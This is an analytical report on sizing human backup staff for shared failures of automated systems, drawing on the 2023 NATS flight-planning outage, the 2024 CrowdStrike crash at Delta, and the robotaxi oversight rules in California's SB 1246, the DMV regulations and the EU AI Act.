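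The software had processed over 15 million plans since 2018 without this problem, but much of that record came from a version NATS no longer used, so it was weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Tests in June 2024 showed that the original version would have set the plan aside for staff and carried on with the others, but a 2021 rewrite had dropped the necessary check.

A backup can work well when the fault affects only the primary system. In July 2025 NATS resolved a radar-related fault by quickly switching to the backup (Topham, 2025, *Air traffic control failure an isolated incident, says UK minister after meeting*). The problem lasted 20 minutes. Even so, International Airport Review's *Second major air traffic control technical outage in two years* reported more than 150 cancelled flights.

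### How fast people could enter the plans

When both systems were down in 2023, staff typed in flight plans by hand. They could enter about 60 an hour, while the program handled 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. The control centre at Swanwick in southern England had seven terminals for this work, so staff entered one plan per terminal about every seven minutes. NATS's other centre, at Prestwick in Scotland, also had terminals, but its staff were trained only to make small corrections.

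More typists might not have helped much. NATS found in its own investigation that all the incoming data came out of a single printer, hard-wired to the system, in a format that staff had to translate before typing. A planner who multiplied the number of trained people by their typing speed would have missed both limits. A company can find out how much work a manual fallback can handle by running the whole process for an hour with test data and counting the finished items. The test is inexpensive, and the company can run it long before it needs the fallback.

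NATS also had a store of flight data for the next four hours, but this gave staff only about two hours before they would have to restrict traffic. Some had expected nearly four. The stored data became less accurate immediately because aircraft change speed, route and altitude, and NATS estimates that after two hours there are too many changes to enter by hand. The disruption also adds to the work because airlines file new routes and departure times to avoid it. Staff therefore spent most of their effort updating data for flights already in the air.

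NATS could keep the remaining work manageable only by holding aircraft on the ground. It limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00. These limits did not apply to aircraft already flying or to those leaving from outside Europe and its neighbouring regions, so NATS had to impose them well before the stored data ran out. Staff also exempted 365 flights one by one when they judged it safe. The fallback worked as NATS had designed it to, keeping aircraft safe at a much lower volume of traffic, and the review found no safety incidents that resulted directly from the failure.

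When the panel asked what a larger manual team would cost, NATS estimated that reaching 80% of the automated capacity would take about 200 more staff, on duty around the clock for the seven busiest months, at £10.75 million a year. It also expected a team that large to make more errors. The panel accepted that expanding the team was not worthwhile. The staffing estimate seems plausible, since 600 plans an hour would take 70 terminals at the rate the existing ones achieved.

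### Four hours to reach the right engineer

NATS had four levels of engineering support. Level 1 engineers were always on site and covered 50 to 60 systems each, so they knew none of them in depth. Level 2 engineers specialised in about five systems. They worked on site on normal working days and were otherwise on call at home. Level 3 engineers knew a system's design best, but they worked office hours and had no on-call roster. Level 4 was the manufacturer.

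| Who | First contact | On site | Time from failure to first contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 08:32 | Already there | None |
| Level 2 | 09:06 | 11:47 | 34 minutes |
| Level 3 | 11:53 | Not stated | 3 hours 21 minutes |
| Supplier | 12:39 | Helped by video call | 4 hours 7 minutes |

The Level 2 engineer helped remotely at first. At 10:12 the team agreed that a full restart was necessary, which only a Level 2 engineer could do, and only on site. The roster was based on an on-call engineer arriving within an hour, but the drive took 1 hour 35 minutes because of traffic. The engineer was therefore available for the restart only from 11:47, and the earlier calculation for call-in staff would have to use the actual travel time instead of the roster's one hour.

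The restart then failed because the faulty plan was still waiting in another system, which sent it again every time the flight-plan program reconnected. NATS's engineers thought they had stopped all incoming data, so they ruled out a single bad plan as the cause and looked for more complicated faults. The supplier had built both systems and understood how they worked together, and by NATS's account it found a way to isolate the plan within 20 minutes of the first call. Testing, and a login problem that contributed to a 26-minute delay, took up much of the remaining time before automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

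NATS calculates that if the engineer had needed no travel time, the solution would have come at about 11:23, still too late to avoid the first restrictions. That is correct but understates the benefit, because automatic processing would have resumed at about 12:52, before the limit fell to 30 flights an hour. Calling the supplier earlier would have helped more. If NATS had called it at 09:06, together with the Level 2 engineer, and the repair had taken as long as it did later, the system would have been working by 10:54. This estimate is optimistic, because the engineers' earlier tests allowed the supplier to rule out several causes quickly. Still, the call would have taken almost no effort and no travel. NATS's procedures set no deadline for moving to the next level of support, and no single person was in charge of the whole incident.

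NATS rostered its Level 2 engineers around specialist maintenance. It does none on public holidays, so they stay at home, although airlines told the panel that this holiday was one of the year's busiest days for passengers. Keeping Level 2 engineers on site at both centres at all times would take 102 more staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The panel put the total cost of the failure at £75 million to £100 million. Even if the extra engineers could have prevented that entire cost, they would pay for themselves only if such a failure happened at least once every four to nine years, and the timeline suggests they would only have shortened this one. The panel instead saw a case for more on-site cover in the busy summer months, which seems right.

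### Passengers, hotels and later reforms

NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03, but stranded passengers were still travelling home the following weekend. The failure affected over 700,000 people, including about 300,000 whose flights were cancelled and 95,000 who were delayed by more than three hours. That evening the airspace had spare capacity. At 20:30 Gatwick airport expected four arrivals an hour instead of about 20, because airlines had already cancelled flights without knowing when the system would be repaired. Many airlines and airports told the panel that an earlier warning would have helped them prepare. NATS worried that warnings about faults it might fix quickly would themselves cause disruption. The concern is valid, but a company that depends on call-in staff should probably accept some false alarms.

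Airlines had to find their passengers other flights and, where necessary, hotel rooms. Each could have done so easily after a breakdown of its own, but now they all needed the same seats and rooms, which quickly ran out. Similarly, so many customers telephoned the NATS team managing the traffic limits that the calls interfered with planning the recovery.

The panel made 34 recommendations. According to the CAA's progress report, *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL's August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025), the industry held its first joint rehearsal of a major incident in February 2025 and plans one every year. In a second report under that title, from December 2025, the CAA accepted that NATS had dealt with the recommendation on engineers. The report mentions a revised command structure and new job descriptions, but not a larger roster. Given the timeline, this may be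 the better remedy, provided it gets the supplier on the telephone sooner. In June 2026 the CAA closed the last two recommendations, one of which concerned capacity during a failure (*Addendum*, 2026).

Three months later, on September 8, another NATS flight data system failed. NATS (2026) reports that it handled 6,094 flights that day instead of the roughly 8,000 expected, and that a software problem unrelated to the one in 2023 caused the failure. The reforms may still have been useful, but the new fault suggests that planners should expect large failures to recur, each time with a new cause.

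### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sells a program that watches computers for signs of attack. On Windows, it loads early in start-up and has deep access to the operating system. On July 19, 2024, the company distributed a faulty configuration file that made the program read memory it should not have. Windows crashed, restarted, loaded the program and crashed again. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows.

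CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but most of the others crashed before they could download a correction. Somebody had to start each crashed computer in a repair mode, delete the file and restart the computer. If the disk was encrypted, that person also needed a 48-digit key specific to the computer, and some organisations had stored their keys on servers that had crashed as well. Microsoft soon released a tool that ran from a USB stick and made each repair faster, but a person still had to plug the stick into each computer.

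Recovery time after the CrowdStrike outage depended on how many people were available to repair computers. Suppose a company has 10,000 crashed computers and 50 technicians, and each repair takes 15 minutes. The repairs would take 2,500 hours in total, or 50 hours per technician, which is more than six eight-hour days. If CrowdStrike had withdrawn the faulty file within ten minutes, fewer computers would have crashed, but each crashed computer would still have needed the same repair. Recovery time also depends on where the computers are. Much of a repair is waiting for a restart, so a technician can work on several computers at once if they are in the same room, but not if each is in a different shop.

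CrowdStrike reported that 97% of its Windows installations were online by July 25 and about 99% by July 29. Both figures are percentages of all installations online before the update, including those that never crashed, so they make the repair work look faster than it was. The company had sent the update to all its customers at once and later promised to release such updates in stages.

### Why Delta took longer than its competitors

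The same update hit American Airlines and United Airlines, which had largely recovered within two or three days. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, said staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. Delta's lawyers said about 60% of its most important applications, including their backups, depended on both Windows and CrowdStrike. As at NATS, the backups depended on the same component that failed in the main systems.

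CrowdStrike's lawyers asked why Delta's competitors had recovered so much faster from the same fault. Microsoft's lawyers suggested that Delta had not modernised its computers as the others had, and that the crew-assignment system it struggled with most probably did not run on Windows. Delta replied that it had spent billions of dollars on technology since 2016. None of these explanations is impartial, because all three companies were preparing for a possible lawsuit. Delta sued CrowdStrike that October.

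These explanations are partly compatible. The crashed servers explain the first days of cancellations. Delta said its crew system could not process the unprecedented number of changes, which helps explain why it fell behind the other airlines after many of its servers were working again. Each cancelled flight leaves a crew in the wrong city, and the longer the repair takes, the more crews need new assignments. A planner who counts only the hours needed to restart the machines will miss this backlog of crew reassignments, which may need entirely different staff.

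### Outside help that everyone wants

The two sides also disagreed about offers of help. CrowdStrike said its chief executive had offered to send people and received no reply. Delta said this offer came on the Monday evening, more than three days after the crash, when it had already restored nearly all its critical systems. Microsoft said it had repeatedly offered free help and Delta had turned it down.

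Even a prompt offer of help would have given each customer little if every customer had accepted it. Microsoft said it had assigned hundreds of engineers to work with customers, but even 1,000 engineers would each have had 8,500 computers to repair. Instructions are much easier to share, since CrowdStrike could publish one set for everybody. In Britain in 2023, the supplier's engineers had one customer in trouble and needed only to diagnose the fault, so they could help within minutes of the call.

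A fleet operator that relies on contractors should therefore ask which other companies rely on the same ones. Suppose a company has ten field technicians and an agreement with a firm that has 40. A shared failure leaves 200 machines needing half an hour of work each, or 100 hours in total. With all 50 technicians, the job takes two hours. If four other companies call the same firm and it divides its staff equally, each company gets eight contractors. The first company then has 18 technicians, and the job takes more than five and a half hours. A contract that reserves a fixed number of contractors will cost more, but the operator should count only reserved contractors when planning for a city-wide or worldwide failure.

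### Differences from supervising AI systems

The manual rate at NATS, about 8% of the automated one, shows how much slower work can get when people have to replace a machine entirely. A robotaxi supervisor usually has much less to do, because the car still drives and only needs a question answered. The NATS figure is a better guide to an outage that disables the AI itself. If an office has replaced 20 invoice clerks with AI agents and kept two clerks to approve payments, they can probably process about a tenth of the invoices when the agents stop, or fewer if they are out of practice.

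NATS could also stop most new work by keeping aircraft on the ground. An operator of paused software agents can similarly hold back new tasks. But a robotaxi operator's vehicles are already on the road, like the aircraft that were in the air when the restrictions began.

The CrowdStrike repairs were unusually uniform. Technicians deleted the same file from each computer and did not have to work out what the computer had been doing. An AI agent that stops halfway through a job may have sent a payment without recording it, so somebody has to read its history before restarting it. That review could take far longer than 15 minutes, and its length could vary greatly between agents.

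Both failures were also obvious because the machines stopped. An AI system affected by a shared fault may keep running and make the same mistake in hundreds of places without escalating to staff. Staff would then spend most of their time finding and reversing wrong actions, and neither the British timeline nor the CrowdStrike repairs can be used to estimate how many hours that would take.

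## Legal requirements: ratios, response times and capacity

NATS, Delta and Waymo largely decided for themselves how many people to keep ready for a failure. Lawmakers can restrict that choice mainly by fixing a ratio of staff to machines, setting a deadline for responding, or requiring enough capacity for a stated peak. California has considered all three for robotaxis since 2024, and it now has a law that refers to a peak but does not specify most of the numbers.

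### Fixed ratios

Since December 2023, a guideline from China's Ministry of Transport has allowed fully driverless taxis to rely on remote safety officers in areas that the city government has approved, with at least one officer for every three vehicles. About 100 of Baidu's cars still stopped in Wuhan in March 2026. A Chinese news site reported that they had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform. If so, additional remote officers could not have reached them.

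In California, Senator Dave Cortese's bill SB 1246 at first contained the same ratio. According to *SB 1246* (Senate Committee on Transportation, 2026), Cortese argued that remote staff were responsible for dozens of vehicles at a time and that firefighters had no time to wait for "understaffed remote operators". The numbers changed as the bill moved through the legislature, and *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (Senate Committee on Appropriations, 2026) records the May amendments.

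| Version in 2026 | Remote staff | Technicians on the scene |
|---|---|---|
| March 24 | One per three vehicles | Within 10 minutes |
| Amendments of May 14 | One per five vehicles | Within 20 minutes, at least 90% of the time |
| Assembly hearing of July 1 | No ratio | Reasonable times, in state guidelines |
| Signed September 30 | No ratio, but communications capacity for a peak | Reasonable times, in state guidelines |

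A one-to-three ratio would require 1,000 remote staff on duty at all times for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 14 times the 70 or so that Waymo reported for a fleet of that size. Filling 1,000 posts around the clock takes 4,200 people on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and sickness. A one-to-five ratio would still require 600 posts and 2,520 people. Waymo's obligation would have been smaller, because the bill covered only vehicles in California and not all of them are on the road at once.

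If the 3,000 vehicles requested help as often as the machines in the worked example, their ordinary load would be 15. Each of the 1,000 staff would then work for less than a minute an hour, but the company would have a large reserve. If 600 vehicles sent one-minute requests together, staff could start on all of them immediately, and they could handle 3,000 simultaneous requests in about three minutes.

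The ratio would still not guarantee that the vehicles got moving. It includes no field technicians, and 64 vehicles needed somebody to retrieve them in the San Francisco blackout. It does not help while the connection is down. The ratio also counts everyone on duty, whatever their qualifications. If only 50 of the 1,000 could answer questions about dark traffic signals, 600 such requests would take 12 minutes.

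The research only weakly supported any particular ratio. The Senate committee found studies that recommended from one person per two vehicles to one per 12, and it listed surges in requests among the factors to consider. Legislative staff also relied on the Coventry University experiment, which tested continuous monitoring rather than a surge of requests.

In *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), the Reason Foundation, an American think tank that favours free markets, called the requirements in the one-to-three draft arbitrary and wanted performance-based rules instead. It objected that the ratio was not tied to measures such as requests per hour, trip or mile, and that it treated remote drivers and remote assistants alike although their jobs differ greatly. This is a good objection to using a ratio for ordinary work, since a company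 that halved its request rate would still have to employ the same number of staff. But requests per mile is an average, so a rule based on it would also fail to account for shared failures. A performance rule for a reserve would have to specify the size of a surge and the time allowed to clear it.

The bill's sponsor, the service workers' union SEIU, argued that the blackout had shown existing rules to be inadequate for the number of robotaxis already on the road. The industry asked lawmakers to wait for new state rules to take effect. In the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), staff sided with the industry on this point and recommended removing the ratio. They reasoned that the vehicles would improve and soon make a law based on today's models out of date. Lawmakers had removed the ratio by July 1, which was probably the right decision, but they did not replace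 it with another number.

### Duties without a number

The European Union's AI Act generally does not specify how many people must oversee an AI system. Under Article 14, companies that develop high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, recognise when they are trusting it too much, and stop it in a safe state. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

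Suppose a bank has two trained employees who oversee 500 AI agents that assess loan applications. On an ordinary day, they may well meet this standard. If a faulty update makes all 500 agents request a review at once, a regulator could argue that "support" should have included more colleagues. The bank could reply that its agents paused safely and the delay harmed nobody. The Act doesn't settle the argument, because it sets neither a deadline for reviews nor the size of event that staff must be able to handle.

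For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the law requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. This doubles the staff time, so 600 simultaneous matches at one minute per check take 1,200 minutes.

The oversight duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments move the date to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Robotaxis are largely outside these articles because the Act leaves road vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval rules.

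California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules on April 28, 2026 that come closer to regulating the reserve. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to describe how it assigns requests to remote assistants and how it decides how many assistants need to be available at a given time. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends this duty to deployed vehicles. Neither article sets a minimum staffing level, and a company could comply by describing an Erlang calculation that ignores shared failures.

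The DMV can ask for more through permit applications, which must include a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. For driverless vehicles, the safety case must cover response times for remote assistance and explain how the company tests its plans for incidents. An official who reads it could ask what happens when 600 vehicles request help at the same time. The public may not see the answer, because companies can redact confidential business information.

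The rules also affect who counts towards the reserve. A company may assign a request only to an assistant it has trained and certified for that type of request, and it must keep records of each assistant's certifications. An inspector could use these records to check how many people on a night shift could answer a surge in a particular type of request. Companies must also assess fatigue among remote drivers. The section on assistants contains no such duty, although a shared failure could give them hours of urgent requests.

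Assistants need a valid driving licence, and the DMV confirmed to the California State Assembly that it can be a foreign one. Early drafts of SB 1246 would have required all remote staff to be in the United States and hold a California licence. The final law restricts only remote drivers, so Waymo can still count its assistants in the Philippines towards its staffing.

### Response deadlines

AB 1777, a 2024 California law, set two deadlines that companies have had to meet since July 2026. One is the 30-second limit for answering emergency calls. This limit also applies when a police officer or firefighter uses the voice device on a vehicle. The person who answers must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs.

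A company can meet this deadline with very few people. If calls were as frequent and as long as in the San Francisco blackout but arrived independently, four dedicated people would answer all but about one in 700 within 30 seconds. In a real emergency the calls would probably cluster, and ten calls in the same half minute would need about ten people, which is still far fewer than it takes to answer the vehicles' own requests.

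Meeting the deadline could lengthen the vehicles' queue. If four of the eight free supervisors in the worked example move to the telephones to meet the legal limit, clearing the 600 requests takes 150 minutes instead of 75. This may be the right priority, since the callers are firefighters and ambulance crews, but more vehicles standing in the road for longer will lead to more calls.

The second deadline applies when an official sends a message marking an emergency area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. Software can do this without any staff time. If the message is sent early enough, it also reduces the size of a shared failure by keeping vehicles out of the area.

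The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, not to the vehicles' departure. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), vehicles already inside must exit, and the department may restrict or suspend the company's permit if they do not. But a vehicle stuck in traffic may be unable to leave. If 40 vehicles receive the instruction and half cannot find a route out, the company could meet its deadline and receive 20 new requests for help in the same minute.

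### Capacity for a stated peak

The governor signed SB 1246 on September 30, 2026, as Chapter 1021, and it becomes operative on July 1, 2028. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reprints the official text, but the website's own summary still describes the one-to-three ratio, which is not in the law. Companies must have enough communications capacity for "the maximum number of concurrent remote assistance or teleoperation sessions" that they identify through their operational design, hazard analysis and capacity planning. They must also ensure, through staffing and assignments, that remote staff can "immediately respond to all calls or incidents" for which someone requests their support.

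Like the N-1 rule for electricity grids, this requirement is based on the largest event, but it applies that maximum only to communications. A company that expects up to 600 sessions at once must arrange network capacity for 600, but the text does not explicitly require any particular number of people to conduct them.

The company also chooses the maximum. In Britain, the energy regulator approves the grid operator's policy on which losses to cover, but SB 1246 does not require anyone to approve a robotaxi company's figure. In the worked example, a company that treats all requests as independent might choose 17, the most open at once on an ordinary day. A company that considers a blackout would choose 600 and have to pay for much more capacity. Unless the DMV checks the analysis, a company therefore saves money by doing it carelessly.

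The word "sessions" creates another difficulty, because a session presumably begins when an assistant picks up a request. Ten assistants who each handle one vehicle can never have more than ten sessions in progress, however many vehicles are waiting. A company could therefore argue that its staffing level determines the maximum, which would make the requirement circular. The reference to hazard analysis counts against this reading, because a hazard analysis should start from what could go wrong with the vehicles.

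"Immediately" is just as open to interpretation. In the worked example, it could mean 602 supervisors if someone must start on every request within 30 seconds, or 62 if finishing within ten minutes is soon enough. A company might also argue that the duty covers only calls from officials, because it appears in the paragraph on the emergency telephone line. In that case, a handful of people could be enough, though the words "all calls or incidents" suggest a broader duty. The March draft already required an immediate response, but it also included a ratio that determined the number of supervisors.

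The staffing duty does not apply when a wider telecommunications failure, outside the company's direct control, compromises a vehicle's mobile connection. This is partly fair, since assistants can't advise a vehicle they can't reach. But a network failure is one of the most likely causes of many vehicles failing together. The exception also doesn't specify how soon the duty resumes. If 600 vehicles reconnect after an hour, their requests may all arrive in the same minute, which is when the company needs its reserve.

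A contract with a single network provider satisfies the capacity duty. The DMV's rules partly make up for this by requiring a redundant network to monitor driverless vehicles. A planner should test whether the second network could carry hundreds of video sessions as well as basic status messages.

### Field technicians and fleetwide failures

Cities supported the bill largely because stopped vehicles create work for them. In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026), the League of California Cities' transportation advocate points out that existing law does not require companies to send anyone to the scene, which can leave local emergency crews to deal with the vehicle. From July 2028, a company must immediately dispatch a technician when an official requests one or when it learns that a vehicle is obstructing traffic and needs help on site.

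A technician dispatched promptly may still arrive late. Assembly transportation staff considered a maximum arrival time unreasonable because traffic is unpredictable, and the final law instead requires the DMV to write guidelines on reasonable times. In writing them, the department must consider, among other factors, whether a company has enough technicians for several incidents at once, but this provision does not directly require companies to have enough. The guidelines are due by the day the law becomes operative, so companies may have little time to hire before their duties begin.

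The 90% target in the May amendments would have allowed for delays from bad traffic, but also for late responses to a shared failure. Suppose 64 vehicles need a technician on one evening and no technician arrives within 20 minutes. If technicians are on time for the other 576 incidents that year, the company still meets a yearly target of 90%. A separate target for the worst day would be harder to meet, but it would test the reserve much better.

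The law allows a company to hire its technicians from outside. For example, it can use a contractor that relies on towing firms, if those firms also have an arrangement with the highway patrol, local police or another public agency. Such firms should know how to work at an emergency scene. In a citywide emergency, however, the police may want the same trucks, and the law does not require the firms to reserve any for the robotaxi company.

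When a shared failure may create a traffic hazard or impede an emergency response, the company must immediately tell the affected local authorities the location and status of its vehicles. An earlier draft applied this requirement to any event that could affect multiple vehicles on the same system, wherever they were. In Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), committee staff warned that notices about minor incidents could overload emergency officials and leave them less time for other work. The final definition covers only failures that stop, or are likely to stop, a "substantial number" of a company's vehicles in one local jurisdiction.

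The change should reduce unnecessary notices, but the definition now depends on how many vehicles stop in each city rather than on how many requests reach the company's staff. If a bad update stops 600 vehicles spread evenly over 60 cities, the ten stopped vehicles in each city may be too few for a notice, but the supervisors still receive all 600 requests.

It is also unclear whether a blackout qualifies. The definition covers failures arising from shared software, communications, navigation or operational systems, but does not mention the power supply. San Francisco could argue that Waymo's vehicles stopped because their shared software made them wait for confirmation. That seems the better reading, since the law would otherwise exclude the event that prompted much of the debate.

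### Penalties and published records

City attorneys and county counsels can seek up to $5,000 for each violation of the duties on technicians and notices. They can seek up to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. These sums are small compared with the cost of a reserve. In the worked example, going from ten supervisors on duty to 22 would take about 50 more employees. At an assumed $50,000 each, they would cost $2.5 million a year, which equals the maximum $10,000 penalty for 250 vehicles. The penalties do not cover the duty to staff remote assistance.

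The DMV has stronger powers. It may not renew a robotaxi permit unless the company certifies that it complies with the emergency-line and capacity requirements. It can also restrict the fleet's size, service area and hours. Lost fares from a smaller fleet would cost the company far more than a few fines, and fewer vehicles could request help at the same time.

The department needs records that show peaks if it is to use these powers well. Its 2026 rules require monthly reports on immobilised vehicles. These must give the time, place and length of each stop and note whether other vehicles from the same company were blocking a lane within 50 metres. An analyst could use them to calculate how many vehicles were immobilised at the same moment. But the reports cover only vehicles that somebody has to retrieve or drive, so they would probably have included only about 64 of Waymo's 1,593 stops during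 the blackout. They would have shown almost nothing of the queue for remote assistants.

SB 1246 adds a requirement for quarterly records of technicians' response times and companies' responses to fleetwide failures. Earlier drafts also required data on the staffing and assignments of remote assistants, which would have been more useful for judging the staff reserve, but the final law does not.

The DMV will have the full records but only has to publish summary statistics for each company. If technicians' response times average 15 minutes for 500 visits in a quarter and two hours for 60 more on one bad evening, the mean for the quarter rises to 26 minutes. Somewhat slow responses throughout the quarter could produce the same mean. The law lets the department choose the statistics, so it could also publish the longest response time and the largest number of vehicles waiting at once.
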